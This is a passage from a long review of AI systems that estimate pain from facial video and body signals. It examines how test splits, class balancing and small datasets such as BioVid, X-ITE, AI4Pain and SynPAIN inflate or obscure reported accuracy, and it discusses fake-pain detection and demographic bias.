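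Leave-one-subject-out testing, which Lucey and colleagues used, rules this out. Hammal and Cohn's 2012 study used both ordinary five-fold and leave-one-subject-out testing. Alghamdi and Alaghband (2022) ran a ten-fold test, then tried their model on one person they had kept out. Bargshady and colleagues used leave-one-subject-out testing in 2019 and ten-fold testing in 2020. The table gives their results as the two reviews list them. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 0 for a program that never finds pain.

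| Study | Measure | Five- or ten-fold test | People left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammal and Cohn | F1 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Hammal and Cohn | ICC | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Alghamdi and Alaghband | Accuracy | 99.1% | 90.6% (one person) |
| Bargshady and colleagues | Accuracy | 91% | 75% |
| Bargshady and colleagues | AUC | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Hammal and Cohn's comparison is the cleanest, and it shows a large drop. Alghamdi and Alaghband's error rate rose from 0.9% to 9.4%, but testing on one person is weak evidence. If that person rarely grimaced, a model that always predicted "no pain" would also have done well. Bargshady and colleagues changed the model between their two papers, so part of their gap may be real progress. The reviews also report different accuracies for the 2020 paper, and *Facial Expressions as a Nexus* gives 85%.

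Often a reader can't tell which kind of test a study used. In Huo and colleagues' table, 14 of the 33 archive studies include a leave-one-subject-out test, and most of the rest give a number of folds or just "split". Peng and colleagues (80% accuracy), Pikulkaew and colleagues (93%) and Hosseini and colleagues (85%) do not report their test method. Lee and colleagues give the number of training pairs but not whether the test images came from other people. "Five-fold" is also ambiguous, because the folds can be groups of frames or, as with PainNet, groups of people. Still, six of the 33 studies report accuracy above 90%, and Huo and colleagues list none of them as leave-one-subject-out.

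Training and testing on the same patient can be reasonable, since a system that monitors someone for a week could learn that person's face from the first day. But a random split of frames doesn't imitate this, because it puts frames from the same grimace in both the training and test sets. A fair test would train on a patient's earlier videos and test on later ones, and someone would have to label the earlier videos first.

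Progress looks slower, but real, among studies that used leave-one-subject-out testing. Lucey and colleagues' simple classifier had an AUC of 0.84 in 2011, and Tavakolian and Hadid's deep network had 0.86 in 2019, though the two tasks were not identical. The correlation between predicted and actual PSPI improved more, from 0.65 in Zhou and colleagues' 2016 study to 0.82 in Huang and colleagues' 2022 study. The highest correlation was 0.92, in Tavakolian and Hadid's 2019 study.

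### Redrawing the pain levels

Only 251 frames in the archive score 9 or more on the PSPI scale, about as many as one average video contains, and only six score above 13. That is too few for a model to learn all 17 levels separately, so researchers merge them. Lee and colleagues say that many studies do this arbitrarily. Their own grouping, taken from Bargshady and colleagues, labels 0 "none", 1 "trace", 2 and 3 "weak", and everything from 4 upwards "strong", so "strong" pain starts a quarter of the way up the scale.

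Accuracy is usually higher when there are fewer pain levels to tell apart. Rathee and Ganotra's 2016 system was 89.59% accurate at telling pain from no pain and 75% accurate on four levels. ErAS-Net, a 2025 model by Morsali and Ghaffari, reached about 99% with two classes and 94.2% with four. But the number of levels doesn't explain all the variation. In 2015, Rathee and Ganotra reported 96% on all 16 levels, a much harder task. They tested that system with leave-one-out and ten-fold cross-validation, with no sign that they kept people in the training data out of the test data.

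Researchers also discard frames, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. Barua and colleagues kept every frame with a PSPI above 0 but only 2,483 of the 40,029 at 0, chosen at random, to make the four classes more equal in size. The other systems tested on the archive in their comparison table used anywhere from 10,783 frames to all 48,398. On Barua and colleagues' 10,852 frames, always answering "2 or 3", the most common class, is right only 35% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% would be respectable. On the full archive, 75% would be worse than always answering "no pain", which is right 83% of the time.

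Balancing the classes makes sense for training, but doing so in the test set hides false alarms, as Barua and colleagues' counts show. Their system flagged 141 of the 2,483 no-pain frames (5.7%) as pain and missed 28 of the 8,369 pain frames. The last row below assumes the same 5.7% rate for the no-pain frames they discarded, which would bring the total to about 2,270 false alarms.

| The same predictions, counted as | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are correct |
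|---|---|---|
| Four levels, 10,852 frames | 95.6% | – |
| Pain or no pain, 10,852 frames | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Pain or no pain, all 48,398 frames | 95.2% | 78.6% |

Merging the pain levels raises accuracy by nearly three points without any change to the model. Putting the painless frames back raises the share of alarms that are false from one in sixty to one in five. That share would probably be higher in everyday care, because most patients spend much more of the day without a pained expression than people in the middle of a shoulder test.

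The cutoff between PSPI 0 and 1 is also a problem. Barua and colleagues tested their method on DISFA, a collection of videos of 27 young adults watching clips chosen to stir emotion. Nobody was hurt, yet 31% of the frames had a PSPI of 1 or more, against 17% in the shoulder archive. The system reached 96.06% accuracy on those faces too. High accuracy on PSPI levels is evidence that a program can read certain facial movements, whether or not the person is in pain.

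### What the systematic reviews found

The most favorable results in this literature come from a systematic review by Huo and colleagues, who pooled six studies and found a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 98% and an AUC of 0.99. They concluded that it is reasonable to believe AI can judge pain intensity accurately from faces.

The pooled studies can't support that conclusion. To be pooled, a study had to report how many frames of each level it got right and wrong. Studies with leave-one-subject-out tests mostly report errors and correlations instead, so they didn't qualify. None of the six remaining studies, including Barua and colleagues', is listed as leave-one-subject-out. The quality check didn't catch this because Huo and colleagues rated any study with cross-validation as low risk on that point, regardless of how it divided the data into folds.

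But they also found that all 45 studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, often because of the imbalance or because nobody has validated PSPI clinically as a measure of one person's pain. Only three studies tested their model on outside data, and only one included people with dementia. The pooled results also showed signs that smaller studies reported larger effects.

Cascella, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)*, reviewed 25 studies of adults and found similar problems. Samples were small, external validation was scarce, and few studies reported confidence intervals. Models tested only on public datasets often exceeded 90% accuracy, while accuracy tended to be somewhat lower in studies of actual patients. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for distinguishing pain from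 no pain and low for grading its intensity.

But they rated the overall risk of bias as only moderate, with no study at high risk, which seems generous. They had adapted a checklist meant for randomised trials, where there is no need to check whether the same face appears in both training and test data. They gave all 25 studies a "yes" for validation. They also rated Pikulkaew and colleagues' 2021 classifier as low risk, although it is one of the three with no reported split in Huo and colleagues' table.

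### Why 25 people are too few

The archive has too few people even when the training and test sets are split carefully. Leave-one-subject-out testing provides 24 faces for training, while action-unit detectors seem to keep improving until they have about 60. Detecting pain should take more faces than detecting a single action unit. If the four patterns of pain expression found among shoulder patients are equally common, the archive has about six people for each.

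The small number also makes the results uncertain. Lucey and colleagues estimated the margin of error on their AUC with the formula

s = √(A × (100 − A) / n),

where A is the AUC out of 100 and n is the number of examples in the smaller class. With an AUC of 83.9 and 8,369 pain frames, s is 0.4 points, and the margins they print are all below one point. But the formula counts every frame as a separate example. With n = 25, one example per person, s is about 7 points. The truth is somewhere between, but many of the improvements that researchers report on the archive are smaller than 7 points. A single patient whose face defeats the model can move an average over 25 people by up to 4 points.

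Some papers misstate the dataset's size. Barua and colleagues describe their material as videos of 129 people, but that is the number in the original study, and the public release has only 25. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus* repeats the figure of 129 in its row for their paper. Repeated use of the dataset is also a problem. Each new group builds on designs that did well on the same 25 faces, so the field as a whole can overfit to the test set even if every paper splits its data properly.

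Prkachin and Hammal ask for new databases from varied settings, including ones where pain may not occur. More videos of the same 25 people would help little.

### What a fair report of results would contain

Huo and colleagues ask authors to publish the number of test items at each pain level, with accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and F1 for each. They also recommend training with at least ten levels, because a system with three or four is of limited use in a clinic. Those are good requests, but they leave out the split, which probably matters most. A reader who wants to judge a result on the archive needs:

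- a statement that no test person appears in training, and that the authors chose features and settings without looking at the test people
- results on every frame of the test videos, even if the training set was balanced
- the score of a constant answer on the same frames
- the exact boundaries of any merged pain levels, and an error on the original 0 to 16 scale
- results for each person, with a margin of error based on the number of people
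- a test on recordings made somewhere else, with the model left unchanged

Lucey and colleagues' 2011 baseline already met about half of this, but they did not report results for each person and had no second set of pain recordings to test on.

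## Volunteers given heat and electric shocks

Healthy volunteers are the easiest source of new pain recordings. Researchers can cause brief pain on a schedule and collect as many painless clips as painful ones. The three main collections made this way have 87, 134 and 65 people, against 25 in the shoulder archive. Models nevertheless score much lower on them than on that archive, mainly because many volunteers' faces hardly move. On BioVid, the 87-person set, a good video model gets about 73% right on a task where guessing gets 50%.

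### BioVid

Research groups in Magdeburg and Ulm recorded 90 healthy adults aged 20 to 65 for the BioVid Heat Pain Database. Its main part covers 87 of them, 43 women and 44 men. Each sat at a desk with a heating element on the right forearm, near the wrist.

The experimenters first measured each person's pain threshold, the temperature at which heat begins to sting, and pain tolerance, the highest temperature the person would accept. These became levels 1 and 4. Levels 2 and 3 are evenly spaced between them, according to *ospEDA* (2026), a paper on analysing skin signals. For example, a volunteer with a threshold of 44°C and a tolerance of 50°C would get 44, 46, 48 and 50°C, while one with a threshold of 43°C and a tolerance of 46°C would get 43, 44, 45 and 46°C. A temperature of 46°C would therefore be level 2 for the first volunteer and level 4 for the second.

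The machine then applied each temperature 20 times, holding it for four or five seconds (published accounts differ) and pausing for 8 to 12 seconds between stimuli. The researchers cut a 5.5-second clip for each stimulus and 20 more from the pauses, which gave 100 clips per person and 8,700 in all, split evenly among no pain and the four levels of heat. Cameras filmed the face while sensors recorded heart activity, sweat on the skin and tension in a shoulder muscle. Werner and colleagues explain that the experimenter left the room for the main session to limit social influence on the volunteers, who could move their heads freely.

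A second part of BioVid adds electrodes over two facial muscles, and these hide some of the face. It has 86 volunteers, nearly all of whom are also in the first part.

### Labels taken from the heat

The label on a BioVid clip is the level of heat applied. Nobody has to code or judge a face, so the labels avoid both observers' tendency to underestimate pain and the faults of PSPI. The classes are also equal in size, so random guessing would score 50% on two levels and 20% on all five.

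But the label records how strong the stimulus was, which may not match how much pain the volunteer felt. *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment using visual-physiological data modeling* (Nguyen, 2025) calls labels of this kind "standardized proxies for pain" and notes that BioVid's labels are not based on self-report. *Pseudo-labeling based adaptations of pain domain classifiers* (Ricken, Gruss and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people adapt to heat over time, women more than men. The last of the 20 strongest stimuli may therefore hurt less than the first, even though both have the same label.

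Level 1 has a further problem, because it is defined as the temperature at which heat starts to hurt. A blank face is normal at that temperature, but a model that predicts "no pain" is marked wrong. Researchers therefore usually report the easiest comparison first, no pain against level 4.

### What video alone achieves

BioVid has no official split of participants into training and test sets, so researchers divide it in different ways. *A Full Transformer-based Framework for Automatic Pain Estimation using Videos* (2024) holds out one person at a time for testing, while *Distilling Privileged Multimodal Information for Expression Recognition using Optimal Transport* (2024) uses five-fold cross-validation.

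Werner's group could tell the strongest heat from rest in more than 65% of clips using head movement alone. In a later analysis, they found that the range of nodding was 68% wider during the strongest heat than at rest, the range of turning 37% wider and the range of tilting 46% wider.

In 2022, Patania and colleagues reached 73.2% accuracy from the face using a graph neural network, a model that works on connected points, such as facial landmarks, and updates each point from its neighbours. For a volunteer with 20 painful and 20 painless clips, that is about 29 correct out of 40, compared with 20 expected from guessing. A program that never raised a false alarm would reach the same accuracy by detecting only 46% of the painful clips.

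Some newer work tries to adapt the model to the individual. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) adjusts a video model to each volunteer without needing the original training data. *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* (2026) uses a few labelled samples from the new person to form a typical example of each pain level, then compares new samples with those examples. The version of this method that needs no labelled samples is more interesting for patients who cannot report pain. The method uses only skin and heart signals, not video.

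The other main approach is to pretrain the model on other faces, as PainFormer does. The recordings have changed less than the methods. *OpenAHBU* (2026), an open-source toolkit for analysing faces, builds its pain estimator on BioVid and on MIntPAIN, which contains recordings of 20 people given electric shocks.

### X-ITE, and how well people do

The X-ITE Pain Database (Experimentally Induced Thermal and Electrical) extends the BioVid design by adding electrical pain to heat pain. Its 134 healthy volunteers, half of them women, were 18 to 50 years old. *An Automatic System for Continuous Pain Intensity Monitoring* reports that at least 90% of participants were Caucasian, so X-ITE is of little use for testing whether a model works on darker skin.

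Each volunteer received heat on the forearm and electric shocks through two fingers, at three strengths set from their own ratings in a calibration session. For each kind and strength, there were 30 short stimuli and one lasting a minute. The equipment recorded the face from the front and side, the whole body, a thermal image, sound, heart activity, skin conductance and the activity of three muscles. The organisers of a 2025 competition released data from 30 people but had not yet published the full database.

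*Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* (Othman, Werner and colleagues, 2021) used 26,454 short clips from 127 of the volunteers to test whether people judge pain intensity better than software. Each clip belonged to one of seven classes: no pain, three strengths of heat, and three strengths of shock. Two human observers rated a tenth of the clips. They did better than guessing, but beat the simplest automatic model by only about 1%. The best model, a pair of neural networks tested on people it had not trained on, beat the observers by about 7%. Two observers are too few to represent nurses in general, but the result suggests that the video often lacks the necessary information and that a more skilled viewer would not find much more.

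Othman and colleagues also found that the clips the models got wrong often showed little or no facial response. A model trained on blank-faced clips labelled "high pain" learns that blank faces can mean pain. The team therefore duplicated the training clips that an earlier model had recognised with some confidence, which gave the blank ones less weight. Machine learning researchers usually concentrate on the hard cases instead. The duplication improved results on the test clips, which the team did not alter.

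### Faces that do not respond

*Distilling Privileged Multimodal Information* reports that some BioVid studies exclude 20 of the 87 volunteers (23%) because they show no response to pain at the highest temperature each would accept.

These 20 people limit how accurate any face model can be. A model that was perfect on the other 67 and guessed on these 20 would score 77 out of 87, or 88.5%. Published video results are well below that, so non-responders explain only part of the shortfall from 100%. The rest must come from model errors and from people who grimace at some stimuli but not others.

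Excluding the 20 non-responders also inflates a model's accuracy. For example, a model that scored 73.2% on all 87 people and 50% on the non-responders would score 80.1% on the remaining 67. Readers comparing BioVid results should check how many people each study kept.

*Brain mechanisms associated with facial encoding of affective states* also describes the association between people's facial and subjective responses as low. The psychologists applied heat for two minutes at a time while measuring brain activity and facial expression, and concluded that even moderate to strong pain does not produce a constant visible display. The correlation of 0.74 between observer and patient ratings in the shoulder archive may be higher because the archive mixes sore arms with healthy ones and its ratings run from none to severe. Correlations usually rise when the range is that wide.

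*Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating* compared observers' judgments of people's faces with those people's own pain ratings on a visual analogue scale. The two were significantly correlated only when people rated their pain at 30 or more. Below that, observers mostly saw no pain in people who felt some.

A pain expression can be real and reliable in a group average even when a particular person in pain shows nothing. *Vicarious facilitation of facial responses to pain* compared painful with non-painful heat and found clear increases in all four core facial actions. The heat accounted for 36% of the within-person variation in tightening around the eyes and 13% in opening of the mouth. Seeing someone else's expression just beforehand also changed the volunteers' own expressions.

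### Expression as a late signal

These findings may mean that facial expression appears only once pain has passed some level that differs from person to person. The reaction is also delayed, beginning about two seconds after the heat reaches its peak, according to earlier work cited by Othman and colleagues. *Personalized Feature Translation* discards the first two seconds of every strongest-heat clip for this reason.

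On this view, a pained face is good evidence of pain, but a calm face is only weak evidence of its absence. Suppose a grimace appears in 46% of clips with strong pain and 5% of clips without. These figures are invented, but 46% matches the earlier calculation for a program with no false alarms.

| Chance of pain beforehand | After a grimace | After a blank face |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 36% |
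| 10% | 51% | 6% |

If the chance of pain is 50% beforehand, a blank face lowers it only to about one in three. A blank face is almost no evidence against mild pain: if mild pain produced a grimace in 10% of clips, a blank face would lower the chance from 50% to 49%.

A grimace doesn't prove pain either. In the second row, where pain is rare, about half of all grimaces are false alarms even at a 5% error rate. Expressions of disgust could raise that error rate.

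How much this problem affects patients depends on why the volunteers' faces stay blank. Othman and colleagues attribute it to ethical limits, which require laboratory pain to be brief and bearable. If they are right, faces should show more pain after surgery or a hip fracture, and the scores on volunteers underestimate how well automated assessment would work on those patients. But some of the shoulder patients, who had real injuries, also reported pain that a trained observer could not see. Some of the blankness is therefore probably due to the person rather than the experiment.

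### Skin conductance and other body signals

Volunteers whose faces show no reaction may still sweat. Skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity, is how easily a small current passes across the skin, and it rises as the sweat glands become active. On BioVid, it is clearly better than facial video for detecting pain. The last two rows of the table come from Ricken and colleagues' survey of earlier work.

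| Signal | Accuracy, no pain against strongest heat |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Head movement alone | over 65% |
| Face video (Patania and colleagues) | 73.2% |
| Skin conductance and heart signal (Jiang and colleagues) | 84.6% |
| Skin conductance alone (Lu and colleagues) | 85.6% |

The advantage may be limited to strong pain. Benavent-Lledo, Mulero-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Pain Assessment from Multimodal Sensor Data*, found that the average skin conductance in a clip was distributed much the same with no pain as with the strongest heat (level 4), but large swings within a clip occurred only at level 4. The organisers of the 2025 X-ITE competition set the task of telling low pain from medium pain because, according to X-ITE Pain Challenge's *Data & Protocol* (2025), this remains hard, while many studies recognise high pain at rates of up to 90%. Their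 test set had four people, too few to rank the entries with any confidence.

A deeper objection is that body signals track general arousal and not only pain, as Prkachin and Hammal point out. This hardly matters in BioVid, where the volunteers are either receiving painful heat or sitting still, so anything that detects arousal will detect pain. But a hospital patient may be feverish, frightened or on drugs that alter the signal. The sensors also have to touch the skin, unlike a camera. *Non-contact Pain Recognition from Video Sequences with Remote Physiological Measurements Prediction* (2021) tries to avoid this contact by having the model predict physiological measurements from the video.

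### The AI4Pain challenges

Results on BioVid are hard to compare because researchers choose their own splits. The AI4Pain Grand Challenge, which uses recordings from the University of Canberra, avoids this problem by keeping the test labels secret. The 2024 edition used 65 volunteers, with 41 for training, 12 for validation and 12 for testing. Electrodes on the inner forearm and the back of the right hand gave shocks at two strengths, low (the person's pain threshold) and high (their tolerance), 12 times each. The volunteers were recorded with facial video and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses a headset to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Each team had to classify clips as no, low or high pain, and could submit test answers twice.

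Twelve teams took part in the AI4Pain challenge. The winners, led by Pooja Prajod of the University of Augsburg, reached 49.3% and the runners-up 46.6%, according to the *challenge results*. *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists later results on the same test participants alongside its own.

| System | Video | Brain signal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 40.1% | 43.3% | 41.7% |
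| Prajod's team, 2024 winner | 49.0% | – | – |
| Runner-up, 2024 | – | – | 46.7% |
| PainFormer | 53.7% | 52.6% | 55.7% |
| Transformer pretrained by masking | 55.0% | – | – |
| ReFace | 56.0% | – | – |

The organisers do not give the mix of classes in the hidden test set in their protocol. If the three classes are equally common, guessing would score 33.3%, so the 2024 winner was 16 points above chance and ReFace is about 23 points above. But half of the publicly released clips that Nguyen used are "no pain", so a program that always gave that answer would score 50% on them. If the hidden test set has the same mix, the 2024 winner did no better than that program, and the best video model beats it by six points.

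ReFace cuts the face into four quarters and stacks them as input to the model. It scored 56.0%, against 49.7% for the whole face sampled at the same rate and 54.0% for the best whole-face setting. The lower-left quarter alone scored 55.7%. It seems unlikely that a quarter of the face holds almost everything a model needs, and 12 test people are too few to tell. The same ReFace model scored 45.0% on the 12 validation people and 56.0% on the 12 test people, so the choice of people changed the score by more than most of the differences in the table. Gkikas and colleagues did not repeat their runs to test for significance, and they could not check whether the model works equally well for different groups because the dataset has no official demographic data.

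The organisers have since dropped video. The 2025 edition used skin conductance, pulse, breathing and blood oxygen, and 32 teams entered. The best team reached 70.1% and the second 62.9%, according to AI4Pain's *challenge results* (2025). Skin conductance, a clear strength on BioVid, scored 38.5% on the test set in the organisers' simple baseline, while pulse and breathing each scored about 45.7%.

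In 2026 the task changed again, to distinguishing between no pain, pain in the hand and pain in the arm. *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (2026) describes an entry that scored an F1 of 0.815 for detecting pain but only 0.552 for locating it, measured on the 12 people in the validation set. The paper's explanation is that the nerves controlling sweat and pulse respond across the body, wherever the pain is. Hand-designed features beat the best deep network by 7.4 points, which is common when there are so few people to train on.

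### From one kind of pain to another

A system used with patients will encounter pain unlike any in its training data, so the most important measure is how much of its accuracy it keeps when the type of pain, the people and the camera change. Research recordings of adults provide little evidence about this.

Prajod's winning entry in 2024 used features that a network had learned from faces in heat pain to classify faces in electrical pain. It scored nine points above the organisers' video baseline, so some of what the network had learned carried over. But ReFace later scored seven points higher after training only on the 41 AI4Pain volunteers. Because Prajod's team still trained on electrical pain, their result doesn't show how much worse a model trained on heat pain would do on electrical pain without retraining.

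Ricken and colleagues used body signals from X-ITE to test whether models trained on stimuli lasting a few seconds also work on stimuli lasting a minute. The task was to distinguish no pain from the strongest pain level. Accuracy was 78.0% for shocks and 67.2% for heat. Training the model further on its own labels for the long recordings raised these scores to 80.4% and 70.0%. Earlier work by the same group had found that detection gets worse towards the end of a long stimulus, which is a bad sign for patients whose pain lasts for hours.

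Some pain cues carry over between settings better than others. Werner and colleagues measured head movement in BioVid, the shoulder archive, and BP4D, a dataset of 41 young adults who put an arm in ice water and also did seven tasks meant to stir emotions. Pain changed the range and speed of movement in all three. In the two sets of healthy volunteers, people also tended to turn their heads down or towards the painful place. A model that learned this direction from heat pain might miss pain in shoulder patients.

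BioVid and the shoulder archive are the natural pair for a full test across datasets, but they differ in their labels as well as their faces. A model trained on BioVid learns to predict temperature, while the archive's frames are labelled with PSPI scores. A patient who grimaces from effort counts as in pain in the archive but might not in BioVid, so a fall in accuracy between them would reflect both differences. *Non-contact Pain Recognition* uses the archive for cross-database validation, but it reports AUC for that test and accuracy for its BioVid tests, so the drop in performance cannot be calculated from the two figures. A cleaner design would score both datasets by AUC and also train the same model on the archive, to show how much of the loss comes from moving between datasets.

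## Posed and computer-generated pain faces

Some researchers build pain datasets from photographs of people pretending to be in pain or from computer-generated faces. This avoids hurting anyone or filming patients. Real recordings are hard to collect and even harder to share. A relative or guardian usually has to consent for a person with severe dementia, and ethics boards often forbid using the videos in a second study, so the next research group has to record its own. Actors can agree in advance to publication, and a generated face belongs to no real person whose privacy needs protecting.

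Researchers can also choose who appears in posed and computer-generated images. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynPain* that nobody in BioVid is over 65, while the average resident of long-term care is over 83. The drawback is that the people in these images are not in pain.

### Telling real pain from faked pain

Pretended pain looks real to most people, but software can detect differences. In *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain*, Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee (2009) filmed 26 students, 20 of them women, with a forearm in water for a minute at a time. The water was a harmless 20°C the first two times, and the second time the students tried to convince an imagined expert that it hurt. The third time, it was a painful 3°C.

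Software scored 20 facial actions in every frame, and the students' faces moved more in faked pain than in real pain. The largest increase in faked pain was in brow lowering, while the largest in real pain were in mouth opening, raised lip corners and nose wrinkling. Nine of the 26 students lowered their brows clearly more while faking, and none lowered them clearly more in real pain. A certified FACS coder then scored about 15 seconds of each condition by hand, and brow lowering was the only action that reliably separated faked from real pain. PSPI gives brow lowering a term of its own, so someone who fakes pain well could score higher than someone in real pain from ice water.

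A second program learned to use the 20 scores to tell the two conditions apart, and the team always tested it on a student it had not trained on. An early version used summary statistics, such as the median and maximum of each action, and reached an AUC of 0.72. A later version also used how often each action occurred and how long it lasted. Given a student's two videos, it identified the real pain for 23 of the 26 students (88%). The team showed the same videos to 170 untrained undergraduates, who were right 49% of the time.

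The comparison slightly favors the program. The undergraduates judged one video at a time, while the program compared two videos of the same person, which is easier. If its scores follow normal distributions, 88% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 80% on single videos. The order of filming is a bigger problem because every student faked pain first and felt real pain second. The program may have partly learned how a face changes between the second and third minute of an experiment.

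Littlewort and colleagues also filmed a group who felt real pain before faking it, but left that group for a later paper because copying pain one has just felt is a different task from imagining it. Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash (2023), in *Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain*, used the same order with 300 Syrian children aged 6 to 9, who mimicked their feelings after a dental injection.

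Marian Bartlett and colleagues published a larger ice-water study in 2014. According to IASP's *Decoding Fake Pain*, their software correctly told real pain from fake 85% of the time and human observers 51%, which rose only to 54% after the observers had seen pairs of videos with the fake one pointed out. The most revealing movement was mouth opening, whereas in the 2009 study it was in the brows. No single muscle reveals that someone is faking, according to UC San Diego's *Computers spot false faces better than people*, and the difference lies in how the movements unfold over time.

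### The case against using it in court

University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014) suggests uses for the system in security, job screening, medicine and law. Insurers would presumably also be interested in using it to check doubtful injury claims.

Prkachin and Hammal think forensic products of this kind would be "open to abuse and unlikely to be probative". They accept that real and simulated pain differ measurably, but the differences are mostly small, and researchers have found them under very artificial conditions. Someone claiming compensation has a motive to practise, unlike a student acting for a minute with nothing at stake. Claimants may also exaggerate real pain, a case that neither ice-water study covers. Katja Wiech, a pain researcher at Oxford who wrote the IASP commentary, worries about people who express real pain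 in an unusual way, because a system trained on typical faces would tend to classify their pain as faked.

The problem is worse when most claimants are honest. Suppose 1,000 people claim compensation, 100 of them are faking, and the software classifies 85% of each group correctly. It would flag 85 fakers and 135 honest people, so about six in ten of the people it flagged would be honest.

### Photographs of people acting pain

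In *The Delaware Pain Database*, Mende-Siedlecki, Qu-Lee and colleagues (2020) photographed about 276 people aged 18 to 34 at two American universities. Each person posed a neutral face, then showed how they would react to a series of painful events at strengths of 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. Participants could refuse particular uses of their pictures. The public set includes 240 people, and another 24 agreed to have their pictures used in experiments but not released online.

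The poses at levels 2 and 5 were too faint, so the team kept mainly those at level 8. They cut more than 3,600 pictures to 713, and 1,158 paid online raters scored how much each one resembled pain and several emotions. Only 258 pictures, or 37.9%, looked more like pain than like anything else, even though most were meant to show strong pain.

The database was designed for studying how people judge pain, and acted faces are defensible for that purpose because observers can't tell them from real ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to training software, which can tell them apart. A model trained on actors may learn features specific to acted pain, such as very low brows. It would also be trained on few faint expressions, although many real patients show nothing stronger.

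There is some evidence that automated systems are less accurate on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. Littlewort and colleagues trained action-unit detectors on both kinds and tested them on new people. The average AUC was 0.93 on posed expressions and 0.77 on spontaneous ones, and for brow lowering it fell from 0.98 to 0.73. Part of the drop comes from talking, head movement and lighting, which are also present on a ward. A system that Hammal and Kunz published in 2012 shows a similar pattern. Prkachin and Hammal report that it correctly sorted faces into eight categories (pain, neutral and six posed emotions) 84.5% of the time, but correctly distinguished painful from painless heat on real faces 81.2% of the time. Guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time with eight equally common categories and 50% with two.

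Posed photographs are also hard for software to code. Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues ran OpenFace, a free action-unit detector, on 100 of their pictures, which showed well-lit young people facing the camera, and compared its results with a trained coder's. Agreement averaged 0.39 over ten actions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In pictures that raters had not classed as pain, the coder found raised cheeks in 20% and OpenFace in 68%.

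### Whose pain observers see

Raters of the Delaware set classified poses as pain more often when the models were men or White. Among the publicly available pictures, 52% of the men's poses counted as pain, compared with 25% of the women's. The figure was 49% for White models and between 31% and 34% for Black, Asian and Latino models. Some of the difference may come from the acting, if the men made stronger expressions. But 73% of the raters were White, and White raters gave somewhat higher pain scores to White faces. A developer who used the pain pictures as training data would inherit these imbalances, including twice as many men as women.

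Computer-generated faces can show identical expressions, so differences in acting don't affect comparisons between groups. Dildine, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated in Relation to Gender*, put the same movements on Black and White faces of both sexes and showed them to 965 people in five studies. Each person saw only one group, for example Black women, to keep them from guessing that the study was about bias. In the first four studies, neither the race nor the sex of the face reliably changed whether people saw pain or how much. In the fifth, people rated expressions on White faces as slightly more intense across all emotions, at 4.50 against 4.23 on a scale to 7, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis.

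Earlier experiments had conflicting results. In some, observers saw less pain in Black faces, while in others they saw more in Black or female faces. There is much stronger evidence that American doctors give Black patients and women less pain relief and weaker drugs. The study by Dildine and colleagues doesn't prove that nurses' ratings are fair, because its volunteers were not clinicians and had no patient histories. A clinician can also read a face correctly and still give biased treatment.

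In the fifth study, participants could choose among pain, six emotions and a neutral expression. They labelled the generated pain faces as pain only 7.2% of the time and as angry 70% of the time. In the first four studies, where they were asked only whether the person was in pain, participants answered yes about half the time. The faces showed the action units that a review of 37 studies links to pain, so a face can have the right action units without people recognising it as pain.

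### How SynPAIN was made

Taati and colleagues built the SynPAIN dataset at the University of Toronto and partner institutions for less than $800. It has 10,710 still images in 5,355 pairs, each showing the same invented person with a neutral face and an expressive one. The expression is pain in 2,736 pairs and something painless, such as talking, laughing or smiling, in the other 2,619.

The team sent written descriptions to Ideogram 2.0, a commercial image generator. Each description gave an age, a sex and usually a nationality, such as Spanish or Nigerian. Clothing, weight and beards varied between descriptions. Some described the person simply as being in pain, while others listed signs from PSPI ("lowered brow") or from a nursing checklist ("groaning"). The images cover two age groups, 20 to 35 and 75 to 93, and five ethnic groups (Black, White, Middle Eastern, South Asian and East Asian)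 with between 1,032 and 1,179 pairs each. The team looked through the results and removed profile views and unrealistic faces.

They checked the images in several ways:

- **Who the people appear to be.** Two annotators labelled the images without difficulty. They matched the intended sex and age every time, the ethnic group 93% and 90.5% of the time, and the expression 96% and 94% of the time.
- **Whether each pair shows one person.** A face-recognition program found the two pictures in a pair much more alike than pictures of different people, nearly as clearly as in a set of real photographs.
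- **Whether the pain faces show pain actions.** FaceReader, a commercial action-unit detector, gave an average PSPI of 6.7 to the pain faces, 4.3 to the other expressions and 2.9 to the neutral ones.

The PSPI check is weaker than it looks because some descriptions asked for the movements that PSPI counts, so a high score partly reflects Ideogram following instructions. The neutral faces' average score of 2.9 is also strange, since 83% of the frames in the shoulder archive score 0. Either the neutral faces are slightly tense or FaceReader detects pain actions that are not there.

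The faces were also more varied for some groups than for others. The face-recognition program scored 5.7% of pairs of supposedly different East Asian women as nearly identical, compared with 0.3% of pairs of White men. The team had described White people with 43 nationalities and East Asian people with only nine.

### Which faces the software handled badly

Taati and colleagues tested two existing systems on the images. For FaceReader, they counted how often it failed to find a face. For PwCT, a research model from their own laboratory, they used AUC to measure how well it separated pain from the other expressions. PwCT compares a face with a neutral picture of the same person, and was trained on the shoulder archive and on videos of older adults from Regina, Canada.

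| Group | FaceReader finds no face, all images | FaceReader finds no face, pain images | PwCT's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% | 29.9% | 0.697 |
| South Asian | 6.0% | 17.1% | 0.667 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.2% | 7.9% | 0.721 |
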